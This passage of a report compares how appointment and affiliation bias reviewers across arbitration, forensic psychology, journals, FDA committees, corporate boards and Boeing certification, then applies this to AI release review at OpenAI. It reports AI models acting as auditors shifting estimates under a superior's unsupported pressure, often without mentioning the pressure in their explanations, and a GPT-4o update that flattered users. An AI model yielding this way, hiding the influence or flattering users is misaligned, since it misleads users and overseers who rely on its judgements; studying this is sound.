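To isolate the effect of affiliation, Puig and Strezhnev gave practising arbitrators a short description of an invented dispute and asked how the two sides should share the costs of the arbitration. They randomly assigned some participants to read that one of the parties had appointed them, and others to read that the appointment was blind, so they didn't know who had chosen them. Among 266 participants, those who were told that a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely than the others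 to make the opposing party pay.

The party was invented and could never hire the participants again, so they had nothing to gain from favouring it. The result suggests that knowing who appointed them can affect arbitrators' judgement even without a reward. It doesn't entirely rule out the influence of money, because arbitrators may bring habits from real cases, where a satisfied client can offer them more work.

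The arbitrators in the study answered a question about costs, over which arbitrators have a lot of discretion, not about who should win. They might be less biased on a question with clearer rules. Puig also notes that the experiment can't show how individual bias affects a panel's decision. The biases of two arbitrators with opposite loyalties might cancel out, but the members of a release panel chosen entirely by leadership would all be loyal to the same side.

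### Forensic experts misled about their client

Courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how dangerous an offender is. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 such experts to review the same offenders' files. They led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

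The experts thought they were doing real work. The researchers had offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders in return for agreeing to provide paid consultation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The commentary *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) reports that only four participants saw through the deception, and that the researchers discarded their data.

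Each expert assessed four offenders with two standard instruments. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means that about 80% of the prosecution's experts would score an offender above the defence experts' average, compared with half of the defence's experts.

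The bias was greater when experts had more room for judgement. One instrument, the PCL-R, measures psychopathy and requires evaluators to decide, for example, whether a person is "glib". The other, the Static-99R, relies more on recorded facts such as age and past offences. On the Static-99R, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders.

If people who review AI releases behave similarly, who appoints them should matter less when a company compares an automated test result with a score it set in advance, and more when a panel such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

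The difference of 0.85 standard deviations probably overstates the effect on AI releases. It is the largest of several differences, and it compares experts on two opposing sides. A review of an AI model usually has no opposing side, so a better comparison is between an expert with a client and one without. If each side's experts leaned equally far toward their client, that difference would be only about 0.4 standard deviations.

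### What these two experiments isolate

The effect of affiliation is clearer in the arbitrator and forensic experiments than in the Gujarat study. Both experiments assigned people to sides at random, so the sides could not have picked people who already agreed with them. Everyone within an experiment judged the same material, so neither weaker cases nor missing information can explain the difference between sides. Unlike Duflo and colleagues, the researchers did not add checks or bonuses for only one group.

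For the same reason, these experiments may understate the effect of letting an interested party choose its reviewer. A real prosecutor can try several experts and hire the most helpful one. Most studies of real cases include the effect of this selection, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that they can't explain why experts favour their clients.

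*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that affiliation could influence experts in two ways. They may come to feel part of their client's team, and tunnel vision may lead them to emphasise evidence that suits the client and disregard the rest. Both explanations resemble the identification with colleagues that could make an AI company's reviewers lenient. Such identification may also begin quickly, since the arbitrators had only read a short description of a case.

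### Simulated boards that trusted or distrusted AI

AI models can also act as reviewers, and researchers can assign their opinions, as Mao and colleagues did with their simulated company boards. Each board consisted of five copies of OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, all given the same instructions, and decided by majority vote. The instructions for the AI-trusting members described human judgement as "often inconsistent, slow, or biased". Those for the sceptical members called human oversight "non-negotiable" and favoured checking work by hand.

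The boards voted on 154 proposals, made up of 77 texts that each appeared twice, once labelled as written by AI and once with a label naming a human author. The published percentages imply that 80 proposals were sound and 74 flawed. The trusting and sceptical boards each approved 78 of the sound proposals, but the trusting boards also approved 64 of the flawed ones, compared with 11 for the sceptical boards.

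The study shows how much could change if leadership filled a panel with people who shared one outlook, whether or not leadership meant to make the panel lenient. It varied reviewers' attitudes, not who appointed them, so it did not test whether depending on leadership affects their decisions.

Members of the neutral boards were comfortable using AI and avoided taking sides about it. These boards approved 77% of the flawed proposals, compared with about half for boards whose members never mentioned AI. The difference came mostly from proposals to hand executives' decisions over to AI agents, which made up about half of the total. The neutral boards approved 95% of the flawed proposals of this kind, but under two-thirds of those about ordinary business. If people behaved the same way, an AI company that replaced enthusiasts on its panel with moderate insiders might gain less than it hoped.

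The members' risk ratings complicate the earlier estimate that the trusting boards were worse at telling good proposals from bad but no more tolerant of danger. When proposals to hand decisions to AI were labelled as written by AI, trusting members rated the risk of the flawed versions at 4.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.9 among sceptical members. Trusting members also saw less risk in the sound versions, rating them 3.8 compared with the sceptics' 6.3. Their lower ratings of the flawed versions therefore partly reflected a general tendency to see less danger. This tendency had no visible effect on approvals of sound proposals because both kinds of board approved nearly all of them.

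The design probably exaggerates the effect on a real panel. Sceptical members had instructions to value verification, so they unsurprisingly caught more errors. Majority voting among people who think alike also widens small differences. Suppose each member of one five-member board has a 60% chance of approving a flawed proposal, and each member of another has a 30% chance. If the members decide independently, the boards will approve 68% and 16% of flawed proposals, so a 30-point gap between individuals becomes a 52-point gap between boards. A panel with mixed views would usually fall between the two.

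Mao and colleagues also tested whether AI models favour job candidates who trust AI. They asked several models to compare two versions of the same person's CV, one expressing trust in AI and the other scepticism. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trusting version's share of wins was 81 points higher. When the CVs belonged to different people, the margin fell to about 6 points, because qualifications mattered much more. A preference that small would be unlikely to produce a board of five people who all trust AI. A chief executive who knew the candidates and cared about their views could favour trusting ones much more strongly.

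### AI auditors under pressure from a boss or a client

Reviewers who don't share anyone's outlook may still give way when someone important disagrees with them. Wang (2026) tested this in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* by having AI models play a senior associate in an audit firm, who ranks below the partner running the audit. The models checked the reserves of an invented manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

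Each model first gave its own estimate. It then received a message saying that someone considered the estimate too high or too low, with no argument or new evidence. That person was the partner, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer. In every case the client's figure was lower than the audit team's, so calling the estimate too high pushed the model towards leniency.

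The experiment included 9,050 of these follow-up messages, including neutral ones that only asked the model to confirm its answer. It used 12 set-ups from four model families, each set-up being one model with one setting for how much it reasons. The table shows how much the estimates from some set-ups changed after someone called them too high. A change of −100 would move an estimate all the way from the audit team's figure to the client's.

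| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | −14 | −20 | −12 |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning off) | −52 | −17 | −45 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (reasoning on) | −41 | −30 | −49 | −6 |

**A superior's unsupported opinion.** Claude Sonnet never lowered its estimate when the CFO complained, but it changed its answer in 75% of trials when the partner made the same complaint. In the unpaid bills case, its average shift of 20% of the gap would be $220,000. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus rarely became more lenient for anyone, though the partner could often make them more cautious. GPT-6 Luna raised its estimate in 94% of trials when the partner called it too low.

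When models gave way to a partner who disagreed, they usually worked out the new figure again from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the partner. Someone who read only the final report would often find plausible reasoning and no mention of the partner's opinion. A release log that recorded each reviewer's first opinion would show the change.

In some trials the CFO added that the client would soon be hiring and had been impressed by the model's work. In others the partner, who was the model's boss, hinted at a promotion. Wang compared these hints with filler messages of similar length, about matters such as a rescheduled meeting. On average, the hints reduced the models' movement by 5.8% of the gap and raised the share of cases escalated to a more senior person by 41 percentage points.

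Some models flagged the client's offer as a threat to their independence much more often than the boss's. Claude Opus flagged the job hint from the client's CFO in every trial and the partner's promotion hint in none. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 89% and 4%. GPT-6 Astra flagged both hints almost every time. An AI reviewer could therefore recognise a bribe from outside but overlook rewards from its own organisation.

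Praise may explain why the hints made models firmer. Both hints contained it, and an early version of the filler, which said that the partner had found the working papers in good order, also made models less willing to move. For the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet, the experiment can't separate the effect of the inducement on their estimates from the effect of praise. Praise less easily explains the increase in warnings about independence.

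Human auditors have not always resisted clients this well. Wang cites experiments in which pressure from a client led auditors to propose smaller corrections. Wang also cites a 2001 study by Lord and DeZoort in which auditors were more willing to approve badly misstated accounts after a superior told them to. Other evidence is mixed. In a 2024 study, for example, concern for their careers made auditors more cautious about important clients. No human auditors took Wang's test, so these comparisons are rough.

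Wang concludes that the models responded most to whether the person who disagreed had a stake in the outcome. A reviewer from another firm influenced them about as much as a colleague did, and usually more than the client did. An AI company's chief executive has authority over the reviewers, like the partner, and a reason to want approval, like the CFO. The experiment kept these two roles apart, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to one person who held both.

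The cases also had no correct answer, so a change in the estimate was not necessarily a mistake. Each model was pressed only once, by one person, about one invented company, whereas a real executive could keep pressing. Developers update their models often, so a company that used one in its safety reviews would need to repeat the test with each new version.

### How close the experiments come to a release decision

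The effects in the table are in different units, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Who judged | Size of the effect | Distance from a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose and paid the auditor, the fee, re-tests and, later, a bonus | Audit firms, at 473 factories | False reports of compliance fell by 23 points, from 29% of readings | Real reviews with money at stake, but a second test can establish the right answer |
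| Puig and Strezhnev | Whether a party had appointed the arbitrator | 266 participants | About 20 points more likely to make the other side pay | Expert discretion, but an invented dispute about costs, with no safety question |
| Murrie and colleagues | Which side the experts believed had hired them | 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists | Up to 0.85 standard deviations in risk scores | Judging danger from a file is similar, but the gap is between two opposing sides |
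| Mao and colleagues | Attitude towards AI, not appointment | Boards of five GPT-4o members | 86.5% of flawed proposals approved by trusting boards, 14.9% by sceptical ones | A choice to approve or refuse, but by simulated members who owed their seats to nobody |
| Wang, unsupported opinions | Who called the estimate too high | 12 set-ups of AI models | Average shift towards leniency of 0 to 59% of the gap for the partner, and 0 to 17% for the client | Pressure from a boss is similar, but the boss had no stated interest in a lenient answer |
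| Wang, inducements | A hint of a job or promotion, compared with filler | The same 12 set-ups | 5.8% of the gap less movement, and 41 points more escalation | AI models have no career to protect, so human reviewers may respond differently |

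## Evidence from company boards, aviation, medicine and journals

Records from scientific journals, drug regulators, company boards and aircraft makers cover many more decisions than the experiments did. They are harder to interpret because most professions don't assign reviewers at random, and the people under review often have some say in who judges them. A reviewer who approved more often may therefore have had better work to judge.

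### Reviewers whom authors suggest

Many scientific journals ask authors to name people who could review their paper. The editor can invite these people or find others. Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, analysed 7,965 manuscripts submitted to the neuroscience section of PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012, when the journal required authors to suggest reviewers.

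| Source of the reviewers | Manuscripts | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All found by the editor | 4,556 | 67% |
| Some from each source | 2,596 | 79% |
| All suggested by the authors | 762 | 89% |

(The other 51 manuscripts had a reviewer whom the authors had asked the journal to avoid.) The journal rejected 33% of papers when the editor had found all the reviewers and 11% when the authors had suggested them all.

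Some of this gap may come from differences between the papers. An editor who likes a manuscript may be more willing to use reviewers its authors suggested. People may also decline to review a friend's weak paper to avoid criticising it. Author-suggested reviewers accepted 46% of invitations on average, compared with 59% for those found by the editor.

Acuna and colleagues therefore also compared reviewers of the same paper, scoring each recommendation on a scale with equal steps from rejection through major and minor revision to acceptance. Author-suggested reviewers were 0.36 of a step more favourable than other reviewers across all papers, and 0.22 of a step more favourable when both had reviewed the same paper, so about 60% of the difference remained. If the gap in acceptances shrank in proportion, about 13 of the 22 percentage points would remain, though nobody has tested this.

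Authors could also name people they did not want as reviewers, and did so for 24% of manuscripts. Editors seldom invited these people. On 42 papers reviewed by both an unwanted reviewer and one the editor had found, the unwanted reviewer's recommendation was 0.8 of a step harsher on average. The sample is small, and some of these reviewers may have been hostile rather than rigorous. Still, authors seem to have predicted well who would be hard on them. An AI company's leadership might likewise get a much more lenient panel by vetoing a few candidates, even if someone else chose the members.

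*Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager, Parkin and Tamber, 2006) examined 100 papers at medical journals, each with one reviewer suggested by the paper's authors and one chosen by editors. After the first reading, 47 of the author-suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and 10 recommended rejection, compared with 35 and 23 of the editor-chosen reviewers. A study of 329 submissions to ten other biomedical journals, which Wager and colleagues summarise, found almost the same gaps, with 57% of author-suggested reviewers recommending acceptance and 13% rejection, compared with 46% and 24% of editor-chosen reviewers.

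The journals did not tell reviewers who had suggested them, so gratitude probably doesn't explain the difference. Authors may have picked people who already liked their kind of research. Some reviewers may also have known the authors and been reluctant to reject their papers, because these journals revealed reviewers' names.

Two of the researchers rated the reviews without knowing who had chosen the reviewer, and found both kinds about equally good. Author-suggested reviewers therefore seem closer to the lenient but careful reviewer in the earlier worked example than to the careless one. But the ratings covered qualities such as constructive comments and use of evidence, not whether the reviewers had found a paper's errors. At PLOS ONE, editors rated author-suggested reviews slightly lower, but they knew which reviewers they had found themselves.

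The gap disappeared once authors had responded to the comments. At the final stage, 65 author-suggested reviewers and 66 editor-chosen ones recommended acceptance. The stricter reviewers' objections may have led to improvements that satisfied both kinds of reviewer. This study can't show whether the source of the reviewers changed journals' final decisions, because every paper had one of each kind. The PLOS ONE figures suggest that the source can change decisions when authors have suggested all the reviewers. PLOS ONE has since stopped asking authors for suggestions.

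### Drug advisers with ties to the manufacturer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a new drug. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, these committees only advise, but the FDA usually follows their advice. Its approval decisions matched the committee's recommendation in 30 of 34 votes on drugs for digestive diseases, according to figures in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021).

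The FDA appoints the members of its advisory committees (GAO, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026), so a drug's manufacturer does not choose who votes on it. But some members consult for the manufacturer, own its shares or receive its research grants. Their votes therefore help to show how financial ties affect reviewers when the company under review cannot appoint them.

The largest study of these votes, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), covers 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Its results are odds ratios. The odds of a vote for the drug are the chance of voting for it divided by the chance of voting against it, so an odds ratio of 1.49 means that members with a tie had odds 1.49 times as high as members without one. The last column of the table converts the odds ratios into percentages, assuming that members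 without ties vote for a drug 60% of the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Votes for the drug, if untied members cast 60% |
|---|---|---|
| To the manufacturer and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
| To the manufacturer only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| On an advisory board, for the manufacturer only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

On FDA advisory committees, members with ties only to a drug's manufacturer favoured the drug, while those who also had ties to its competitors voted much like members with no ties. One possible reason is that an expert with several clients depends less on each. Another is that approving one client's drug may hurt another client. Members who had received honoraria from both the manufacturer and its competitors were even less likely than untied members to vote for the drug, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of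 Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

The contrast is uncertain because the two estimates may not differ significantly from each other, even though only one is statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the estimates as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference between 1.49 and 1.16. The evidence that exclusive ties matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that having several clients removes the problem. If exclusive ties are more harmful, an AI company's own staff are in the worst position, since they usually have only one employer.

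Other studies disagree about whether ties affect votes. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association, describes a 2005 meeting about three painkillers. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

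But that meeting was unusual. The study analysed votes from 76 meetings between 2001 and 2004, and excluding every member with a tie would not have reversed any recommendation. Members with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug, the opposite of what self-interest would predict. Perhaps experts who work with the industry view new drugs more favourably in general. In that case their votes reflect agreement with drug companies more than dependence on one of them. The study found no clear effect of ties to the drug's own manufacturer, but it could test for one at only 11 meetings.

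Several later studies found no link, though they may have been too small to detect one. Khan and colleagues had only 33 votes from members with ties to the manufacturer. Their odds ratio was 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.39, which includes Pham-Kanter's 1.49. In testimony for CSPI (2024), a US consumer group, a former FDA employee said that a study of meetings from 2008 to 2014 had found no link between votes and interests that merely gave the appearance of a conflict, but acknowledged that the study had limited statistical power. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed.

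These studies probably understate the effect of unrestricted ties, because the FDA excludes some members with conflicts before they can vote. GAO counted 15 recusals among 496 invitations to 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between 2018 and 2025. The FDA let only one member with a financial conflict take part. Some people whom researchers count as having no ties may also have indirect ones. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that 38% of meetings from 2013 to 2022 included a patient or consumer representative who was active in a group with funding from drug companies. The study did not examine how these representatives voted.

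Excluding experts with ties can also reduce a committee's expertise. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that after a law effectively kept such experts off the committees, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. An AI company that replaced its staff reviewers with outsiders who knew less about the technology could likewise end up approving more releases. The paper's results also depended on the definition of a tie. Under the FDA's narrow definition, ties were associated with slightly more votes for approval, but under a broader one they were associated with fewer.

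At these meetings, financial ties are linked to favourable views much more strongly among members of the public who speak before the committee than among its voting members. Drug companies sometimes recruit patients to speak and pay for their travel, according to researchers and public interest groups whom GAO interviewed. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. A company can look for speakers who already support its drug, so the payments may have changed few minds. Because companies can pick speakers while the FDA picks voting members, the difference between the two groups suggests that choosing the person may matter more than paying them, although speaking for a drug and voting on it are different tasks.

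### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, but the chief executive often influences who joins the board. Stock exchanges classify directors as independent if they have no job or significant business with the company, so a chief executive's friend can qualify.

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) proposed a measure called *co-option*, the share of a board's directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. It ranges from 0, when all the directors joined before the chief executive took office, to 1, when they all joined afterwards.

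Take a board of ten:

| | Joined before the chief executive took office | Joined afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Not independent | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Seven of the ten directors are formally independent, but co-option is 0.5. Only three directors are independent and were appointed before the chief executive, so the board scores 0.3 on a second measure, which Coles and colleagues call non-co-opted independence. These numbers are close to the averages for the large and medium-sized US companies they studied, which were 0.69 for formal independence, 0.47 for co-option and 0.34 for non-co-opted independence.

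If two of those three long-serving directors retire and two new independent directors replace them, formal independence stays at 0.7, but co-option rises to 0.7 and non-co-opted independence falls to 0.1. In the real data, too, formal independence stayed roughly constant during a chief executive's time in office while co-option rose.

Coles and colleagues used data from 1996 to 2010 to compare boards with more and less co-option. The standard deviation of co-option was 0.32, or about three seats on a board of ten. An increase of that size from the average went with three changes:

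- **Dismissal:** poor share performance normally makes a chief executive more likely to lose the job. This link became almost two-thirds weaker.
- **Pay:** the chief executive earned about 7% more, or $345,000 a year. Pay did not become more closely tied to performance, so the extra money was probably not compensation for taking on more risk.
- **Investment:** spending on buildings, equipment and other physical assets rose by about 3%. Some chief executives like to run bigger companies, so this may be a sign of weaker control, but the investments may also have been good ones.

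The result on dismissal is about how closely departures followed poor performance, not how often chief executives left. In the same estimates, early departures among chief executives with average results were more common where more of the board was co-opted. The researchers also had to guess which departures were forced, and counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced.

Directors' formal independence did little to explain chief executives' dismissals or pay. Coles and colleagues found that independent directors appointed after the chief executive seemed to monitor no better than other directors appointed after the chief executive. Boards with more independent directors from before the chief executive's time tied dismissal more closely to performance, paid the chief executive less and invested less. Formal independence probably explains little because it combines these two groups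 of independent directors. The earlier directors don't owe the chief executive their seats, and many of them helped to choose that person. Those who came later may be grateful for the appointment, or may have got it because they agreed with the chief executive, and the timing of their appointment doesn't show which.

The pattern could have other causes, because co-option rises with a chief executive's time in office and a long-serving chief executive may be powerful for other reasons. Coles and colleagues adjusted for tenure and for directors' inexperience, and compared each company with itself over time. They also tested the effect of co-option using the 2002 stock-exchange rule on board independence. Companies that fell short of the rule appointed new independent directors, all of whom arrived after the chief executive, so a rule meant to strengthen oversight also raised co-option. In this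 test, the effect on pay remained clear, the effect on dismissal was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on investment was no longer distinguishable from chance.

Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, applied the measure to corporate misconduct, which is closer to safety than pay is, using records of penalties US companies received from 2001 to 2015. A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was associated with 4.3% more misconduct, or about $323,000 more in fines. Breaches of environmental and workplace rules accounted for more of this difference than other kinds of misconduct.

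Co-opted directors also attended fewer meetings and put fewer items on the agenda, which suggests they made less effort as well as being more tolerant. The link was stronger where directors had more reason to worry about their careers. This fits the idea that directors avoid conflict to protect their prospects better than the idea that concern for their reputation makes them vigilant. Zaman and colleagues checked the result using chief executives' sudden deaths, which change co-option for reasons unrelated to misconduct. But penalties reflect only the misconduct that regulators catch, and the 4.3% effect is modest.

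Co-option may also have benefits. Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021), in *The bright side of co-opted boards*, studied 1,709 US companies from 1996 to 2009. At a typical company, one extra co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year. The association came mainly from co-opted directors who were formally independent, and was weak and unstable when the researchers counted all co-opted directors. They suggest that managers take on riskier research if the board will not dismiss them when the research fails.

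Both findings may result from the same tolerance of failure. But a company bears most of the loss from a failed research project and only part of the harm from a dangerous AI model, so a board that is good for innovation may be poorly suited to approving releases.

Anyone can calculate co-option for an AI company from public records. When OpenAI's safety committee became independent of management in 2024, three of its four members had joined the board after Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019, so its co-option was 0.75. The exception was Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. But co-option measures only whether directors joined after the chief executive took office, so it does not show how much influence Altman had over the other three appointments or how those directors would vote on a release.

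### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. These employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design meet its safety rules, while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

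In earlier decades, the FAA selected such engineers itself, and they dealt directly with its technical staff. In 2005 it created a system for authorising whole companies, which Boeing joined in 2009. Boeing then chose the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people at Boeing eventually held this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In its final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. At least four of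 the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees in this role who replied, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures don't show how often reviewers gave in to the pressure. Nobody has published a similar survey from the years when the FAA chose the engineers. Those engineers were also on Boeing's payroll, so some of them probably felt pressure too.

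Reviewers employed by the FAA did not always prevail either. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's engineers and accepted Boeing's position. Boeing did not appoint those managers and could not dismiss them.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA, from 2022, to approve each new person a manufacturer selects for this work. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with these employees, with fines for those who do, and requires the FAA to give the employees advisers from its own staff. But manufacturers still propose, employ and pay the people who do the work.

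An expert panel required by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and about whom to furlough first. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for a series of safety violations at Boeing. In one of them, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the required standards. The violations took place in late 2023 and early 2024, so the new law had not ended such pressure.

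### The closest setting to an AI release

Boeing's system is the most similar to an AI company's review of its models. In both, employees judge whether their own company's product is safe enough, managers with a launch date to meet influence the reviewers' careers, and a mistake could kill many people. The reviewers also learn about problems that outsiders would not know to ask about, as the simulator test shows.

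Boeing's engineers differ from AI reviewers in two important ways. They apply detailed rules that a regulator wrote and are supposed to answer to that regulator, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group apply the company's own framework and advise the executive who appointed the group. The forensic experiment found more bias where experts had more room for judgement, so appointment may have a greater effect at an AI company than at Boeing. On the other hand, each Boeing engineer approves a small part of an aircraft, while an AI panel considers the whole release, so its members may find it harder to assume that someone else will catch a problem.

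Each of the other settings differs from AI release review in an important way. Drug advisers face the most similar question, because they weigh a product's benefits against its risks on incomplete evidence, but the manufacturer does not appoint them. Studies of boards measure the influence of appointment more directly, but mostly look at how directors treat a chief executive over several years. Studies of journals show the clearest difference in approval rates, but authors only suggest reviewers, and an editor makes the decision. A bad paper also usually does less harm than an unsafe aircraft, so journal reviewers may be more willing to do a colleague a favour.

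Boeing's records show that reviewers chosen by the company whose designs they review come under pressure and sometimes fail to pass on a warning. They don't show how many extra approvals result, because nobody has published how often Boeing's engineers refused a design compared with engineers chosen by the FAA.

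## What is known about actual AI release decisions

No AI developer publishes a list of the releases its reviewers have approved and refused. Outsiders know of a few individual decisions from company announcements, journalists and one lawsuit. Most of these decisions concern OpenAI, and the accounts often leave out who reviewed the model.

### Delays requested by OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release, but for almost two years the public did not know whether it had ever delayed one. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He said only that it could request delays until the company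 had put certain protections in place.

Kolter answered the question six months later. Testifying in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee had often asked for more information or data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the court transcript, reports that he described no pushback from the company. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial as it happened, also recorded two formal requests.

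This is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers, because it comes from the committee's own chair under oath. The testimony also helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or whether the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that leadership appoints, had already recommended releasing them. If the group had, the two requests would be rare examples of a more independent reviewer judging the same model more strictly than a less independent one.

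Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many releases the committee has reviewed. When Kolter testified, it had been independent of management for about 20 months. At the pace David Robinson saw, OpenAI would have made about six frontier launches in that time. Two delays out of six would suggest that the committee is fairly demanding. If it also reviewed smaller updates and considered 40 requests in all, two formal delays would be only 5%. If OpenAI later released both delayed models, the committee's final approval rate could still be 100%.

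Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee's authority, because the committee made formal requests only when it expected management to agree, or because the company's own staff wanted more time. We can learn more about what the committee knows from the informal delays. If it often had to ask for more data, its first briefings must often have left out something it wanted.

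### The GPT-4o update

The directors on the committee see a model only after employees have done most of the checking. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's in-house testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, but the company released it anyway.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's post of 2 May, the model had done well in automated evaluations before the launch, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company decided to trust the trial results and launch the update. It began withdrawing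 the update three days after the release and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The testers raised their doubts even though they depended on OpenAI for their jobs, so that dependence doesn't explain this failure. The failure came at the next stage, when someone had to weigh a vague concern against encouraging numbers. OpenAI's post doesn't name the person who made that choice. An outside tester with the same vague concern might have had no more success. The testers also hadn't formally refused the update, so whoever made the choice discounted a warning, which is less serious than overruling a refusal.

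OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial results looked good. This rule change gave testers' opinions more weight but did not change who appointed the testers.

### Two launches that OpenAI postponed

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it once it is released. Sam Altman announced the delay about a week before the planned launch. He said the team needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

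OpenAI released the model in early August as gpt-oss. Its staff had first trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see what a malicious user could achieve. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold for biological or cyber risk. That conclusion favoured release, but the test could have produced the opposite result. OpenAI often publishes the group's conclusions about thresholds in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The delay may also be one of the two that Kolter's committee requested, though neither he nor Altman has linked them.

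The second launch was GPT-6 Astra's, in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities, and that it would slow Astra's development and add safeguards before any release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. It also estimates that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. Some of these measures were a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

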